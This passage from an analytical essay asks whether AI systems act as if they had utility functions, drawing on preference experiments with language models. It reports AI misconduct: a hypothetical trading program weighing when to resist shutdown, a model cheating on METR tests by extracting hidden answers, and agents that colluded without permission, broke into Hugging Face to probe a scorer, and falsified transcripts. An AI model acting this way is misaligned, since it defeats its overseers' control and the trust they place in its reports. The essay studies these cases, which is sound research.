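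Training can also make a program seek resources even if none of its goals concern resources. One commenter described how this might happen to a chess program that learns how to search through possible moves. If it searches very widely early in a game, it may fill the computer's memory, and the operating system may close other programs to make room. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training reinforces the wide search. This would happen without the chess program ever representing the other programs. This is only a thought experiment, but it means that a utility function over chess positions doesn't guarantee that a program will affect only the chess game.

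Competition could select for agents that care about outcomes even if training doesn't. A commenter imagined school pupils who play a stock market game and only want the prices to show their favourite numbers. They would leave easy profits for others. Another commenter replied that they would soon run out of money, and that players who traded consistently would then set the prices. That is true if the pupils have to live with their losses. If the teacher refilled their accounts every morning, they could go on indefinitely, and so can an AI system if a company keeps paying for it whatever it wastes.

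Shah now thinks it more likely that powerful AI will pursue goals, because he has come to see reinforcement learning with large neural networks as a more likely way to produce powerful AI. But he still doesn't think it is clear that this kind of training leads to goals.

### Assumptions that make the description predictive

To predict what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises utility, we have to add at least four assumptions:

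| Assumption | What supports it | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices between outcomes are roughly consistent | Makers, users and competitors have reasons to remove waste | Where inconsistency is rare or cheap |
| Its utility depends mainly on future states | Training rewards the results of long tasks | In situations unlike those in training |
| More resources would bring it more utility | Many aims, such as wealth, have no upper limit | If the aim is easy to satisfy, or it cares about whatever it would take resources from |
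| Its beliefs are roughly accurate | A system that predicts badly is not much use | On subjects where nobody has tested it |

Bales mentions the need to restrict beliefs as well as utilities, because an agent with strange enough beliefs could do anything in pursuit of an ordinary goal. This is the easiest of the four assumptions to check, since we can compare an AI's forecasts with what happens. The second is the hardest, because we would need to know what the AI would do in situations it has not yet faced.

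Bales suggests that once we know this much about an AI, its goals may tell us more than the mathematical form of expected utility. If a trading program wants its portfolio to grow and understands markets, we can predict that it would rather not be switched off while it is making money. We need utilities to predict what risks it would take to stay on. Suppose it assigns 1 to continuing to trade, 0.8 to letting the engineers switch it off and manage the portfolio themselves, and 0 to being caught resisting. If the chance of being caught is q, resisting has an expected utility of 1 − q, so the program will resist only if q is below 20 per cent. If it assigned 0.99 instead of 0.8 to letting the engineers take over, it would resist only if q were below 1 per cent.

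## Do today's AI systems behave as if they had utility functions?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions about imaginary choices, so researchers can test them much as Andreoni and Miller tested their students. The models' choices often fit a utility function well. There is much less evidence that this function drives what they do outside the test.

### Dividing a budget

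In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues ran an early test on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now obsolete. They had it divide budgets between two goods in four areas: risk, payments over time, sharing with another person, and food. They checked 100 sets of decisions in each area against GARP, the axiom from the second section. The number of sets with no violation ranged from 81 for sharing to 95 for risk. By comparison, 99.9 per cent of simulated shoppers who picked random points on their budget lines violated the axiom.

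This supports the behavioural reading of a utility function, because the experimenters fixed the outcomes in advance and almost anyone choosing at random would have failed. It doesn't support the psychological reading, because a ten-line program that always spends half its budget on each good would pass every time, and would even buy less of any good whose price rose.

Later work suggests the result is less general than it looked. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that Chen's test used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and that the axiom may be harder to satisfy in richer settings. It also cites Wen's 2025 finding that telling a model to act as an "economist" or a "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially less consistent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and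 the subject. The survey also notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent. If a line in the prompt can change the choices this much, it is unclear whether the tests measure the model or the role it is playing.

### Choosing between a kayak and less poverty

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models about a much wider range of things. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they gave a model two of these, labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only a one-letter answer. They usually asked each question ten times and put the outcomes in both orders.

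The answers sometimes varied, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies too:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Here μ(x) is the average utility of x, σ²(x) is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the kayak has an average utility of 1 and a parrot 0, and each has a variance of ½, the language model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time.

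They then used the fitted utilities to predict choices left out of the fit, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. The chance that a model's preferences among three random outcomes were circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) fell below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for choices made by coin toss. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

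Some of the preferences were disturbing. In those that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, saving one Japanese life had roughly the same utility as saving ten American lives. They described the utility of saving N lives as a ln N + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. Suppose the function is ln N + 2.3 for Japan and ln N for the United States. Saving one Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so does saving ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers say the model may deny such a preference if asked outright.

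Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and do more than repeat opinions from their training data. The fit between the utilities and the models' choices does support the behavioural claim that the models act as if they had utility functions, because the researchers drew up the outcomes beforehand and the utilities could have failed to predict the choices not used to estimate them.

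"Utility Engineering" reports two further results that bear on the psychological reading. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But these answers only show what a model says it would do. The паper also describes a linear probe, a simple formula trained to calculate an outcome's utility from a model's activations. In large models, the probe predicted preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Information about the preferences is therefore present inside the network, but to show that the network uses it, one would have to alter those activations and see whether the choices changed.

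### Reordering, rewording and declining to choose

The order of the options can strongly affect a model's choice. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered A whichever outcome came first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither". If a model always answers A, averaging over both orders gives each outcome half the wins. This averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting the models' other choices.

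That is some evidence for indifference, but a model that always answered A without comparing the outcomes would produce the same even split. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, always preferred the first offer it saw. Averaging over both orders would give all the offers the same utility, as in the function from the second section that fits every agent. An experimenter could test for indifference by adding ten dollars to one of the outcomes. An indifferent model should then prefer that outcome, but a model with what Thornley calls a preferential gap might not.

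Rewording seems to be less of a problem, at least for GPT-4o and its smaller version, the two models that Mazeika and colleagues checked most closely. Their utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the labels or put the questions after long stretches of unrelated code.

Offering a neutral option makes a much larger difference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral. A forced choice would have turned all of these into preferences. A test that always forces a choice can't show that a model has no preference, but Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign that a model's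 preferences are more complete.

"Depends" need not mean indifference either. Someone asked to rank truthfulness against privacy might reasonably want to know whose secret it is. On this interpretation, the experimenter has described the outcomes too coarsely for the model to rank them.

Mahajan and colleagues also compared these answers with the models' choices in detailed moral dilemmas. They ranked the 16 values in both tests and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 none. When the largest Llama 3.1 model had to pick a side in both tests, agreement was about 0.2. Agreement rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally in the abstract comparisons, because only its firmer preferences then counted. But when models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and agreement typically fell to around zero or below.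 So the firmer preferences predict some choices in context, which supports the behavioural reading for those preferences but not for a complete ranking.

### One ranking or several?

Fitting a utility function to a model's answers assumes that inconsistent answers are random variation around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven models whose trained parameters are public. The models repeatedly judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

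If x usually beats y, and y usually beats z, then x should beat z at least as often as it beats y, and at least as often as y beats z. The models broke this condition more than chance would explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order of the question fixed. The researchers conclude that no single ranking with random noise can account for the answers.

This objection to Mazeika and colleagues is too strong, because the test assumes equal noise for every item, while the formula in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.4. The formula then has y beating z 98 per cent of the time, but x beating z only 75 per cent, because the utility of x varies so much. The condition fails even though the averages give a single ranking.

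A true circle is harder to explain. GPT-OSS 20B, a model from OpenAI, chose more often than not to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No assignment of average utilities can produce all three majorities. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use one or another in each answer, much as the board of directors in the last section could vote in a circle although each director was consistent. Their mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did.

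For Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, one ranking was enough in three of the four tasks, even though its answers had failed the consistency test there too. A mixture of rankings therefore can't be the whole explanation. The models also gave inconsistent answers about the sizes of cities, which aren't a matter of values, so some of the inconsistency over jokes and car accidents may come from difficulty comparing things rather than from competing values. Chawla and colleagues say they are describing behaviour, not a mechanism. Their results support a behavioural reading with several utility functions but don't settle the psychological reading.

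### Will a model work for what it prefers?

A model motivated by a preference should do better work when good work would bring about what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer models. They first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the remaining choices, so the earlier finding also holds for newer models.

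They then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

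| What differed between the prompts | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

Each percentage is for the prompt named first, and 50 per cent would mean no difference. The preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The results for the appeal to effort show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference.

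A defender of the psychological reading could answer that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or didn't think that extra effort would help them win. Either way, they would have had no reason to try harder, however much they wanted the prize. But the models wrote worse when the prize was harmful, so the text about the prize did affect their writing. Training them to avoid assisting with harm may have caused this, without any ranking of outcomes.

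The result still counts against the idea that these utilities work like a person's desires. If the woman had told a survey that she longed for her partner's ruin, but had worked no harder for it than for anything else, we would have doubted her answer. Zhou and Ackerman mention work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had little or no consistent effect on how well they performed tasks. The preferences therefore seem to predict some of the models' other choices, but not how hard they try.

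### Envy, retaliation and panic

Economists use questionnaires to measure how much people care about others' payoffs, and the answers partly predict how people behave in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether this also works for language models. The models' questionnaire answers suggested more concern for their partner's payoff and for the environment than their choices in strategic games did. If the answers reflected underlying preferences, the same concern should have shown in both.

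The weight they gave to inequality was close to zero in both settings, which corresponds to a very low α in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. With α = 0.05, somebody offered a share of 100 dollars would refuse only offers below about 4.50, whereas many people refuse 20. On this evidence, we shouldn't expect language models to give up much merely to make a richer player poorer. But the formula leaves out the offence people take at unfair treatment. A model might ignore unequal payoffs and still pay to punish a player who cheated it. To test this, experimenters would have to compare an unfair offer from another player with the same offer from a random draw.

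Another shopping study provides evidence that context can change a model's choices. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a premium option among others, along with cues that suggested either pleasure or practicality. The average model chose the premium option more than twice as often when the cue suggested pleasure. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36 per cent.

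The larger effect doesn't prove inconsistency, because we could treat "a special treat" and "a normal purchase" as different outcomes. This is harder to argue for the gift card, since the buyer gets the same thing either way. Human buyers also respond to such cues. On either reading, we would need a further assumption about what the cue changes to explain the pattern.

A similar experiment could test a trading model for something like panic. Researchers would give identical copies of the model the same prices, portfolio and initial forecast, and vary only how alarming the news reports sounded. If the copies given alarming news sold more while their forecasts stayed the same, changed beliefs would be an unlikely explanation. The result would resemble the horror film's effect on the students' taste for risk, but it would not show that the model was afraid or that it sold to escape a feeling.

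### How hard models pursue a goal we give them

Most people who use a language model give it a goal in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how far models use their abilities to reach such a goal. Many earlier measures, including that of MacDermott and colleagues, give a low score to an agent that tries hard but lacks skill. Everitt and colleagues instead compare a model with what it could have achieved at its own level of skill:

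goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result at its skill level − random result).

In one of their tasks, a model has to choose two blocks from a set of up to five and build the tallest tower it can. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. One measurement of an 8-centimetre block is therefore typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces this to 0.2. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres, and the model would reach 17.4 if it measured as well as it can. If it reaches 16.6, it has gained 1.6 of a possible 2.4 centimetres over the random tower, so its score is about 0.67.

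Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of a single block, and they tested other skills separately too. In their other main tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program replaced one in five of its actions with a random one and inserted passages from Wikipedia as distractions.

The study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a perfect score. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really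 go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and mostly also in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests persistence is a fairly stable property of a model. But a low score doesn't show that a model failed to maximise expected utility. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have given the models other aims, such as short answers. If a model's utility depends on both the tower's height and finishing quickly, it could stop after one measurement and still be maximising expected utility, like the investor who gives up money to escape worry. We could test this by using some tasks to estimate how much utility the model loses per measurement, then using that estimate to predict the number of measurements in other tasks.

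So the prompted goal explains part of these models' behaviour, and to that extent the results support the behavioural reading. They don't show whether a model wanted a tall tower. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent by changing its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant features that looked like goals could distract it. Its behaviour therefore depended partly on what a goal usually looks like, not only on the goal it had.

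### When cheating counts as success

How well an agent seems to do depends on the success criterion, sometimes greatly. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

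| Attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The model did exactly the same things in all three rows. Changing the criterion alone raises the estimate more than twentyfold. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and other evidence led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

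The time horizon measures success by METR's standard and supports neither reading of a utility function. The cheating is a little more informative, because it is more likely if the model wants a high score than if it wants to solve the task as intended. But a learned habit of trying whatever has passed tests before would also lead to cheating, and METR notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

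### What did the agents at Hugging Face want?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack.

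Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. The agents could already produce answers the scorer would accept, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained them. Many were confident that their task was impossible to solve in the permitted way, so a legitimate solution would have been no use to them. Activity also fell sharply when the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer, although many of the agents had reached the end of their runs by then.

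We reasoned in the same way about the woman and a fire at her partner's business. If the agents had wanted only the answers, we would expect them to have stopped once they had them.

It is less clear whether each agent wanted a passing score for itself. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own task but would give the others information. This may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks, because the agents that organised these experiments often recruited those with little time left, and told at least one that it had no chance of passing anyway. In their written reasoning, agents mentioned wanting to help their "peers". OpenAI had also trained them to work with other agents in some situations, so they may have joined in because of that training rather than because they had weighed up the benefits.

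The written reasoning makes this better evidence for the psychological reading than a survey of preferences, because it shows the agents naming an obstacle, choosing steps to remove it and dropping steps that didn't help. But Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so the investigators warn that their own account may be too charitable. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though apparently only in small trials.

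A direct test would be to tell new copies of the agents that nobody will score their work. An agent whose goal was a passing score should then ignore the scorer, while one whose goal was to help its peers should carry on if their work still counted. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this on the other 95 per cent of the agents because they had no way to run the research model behind them.
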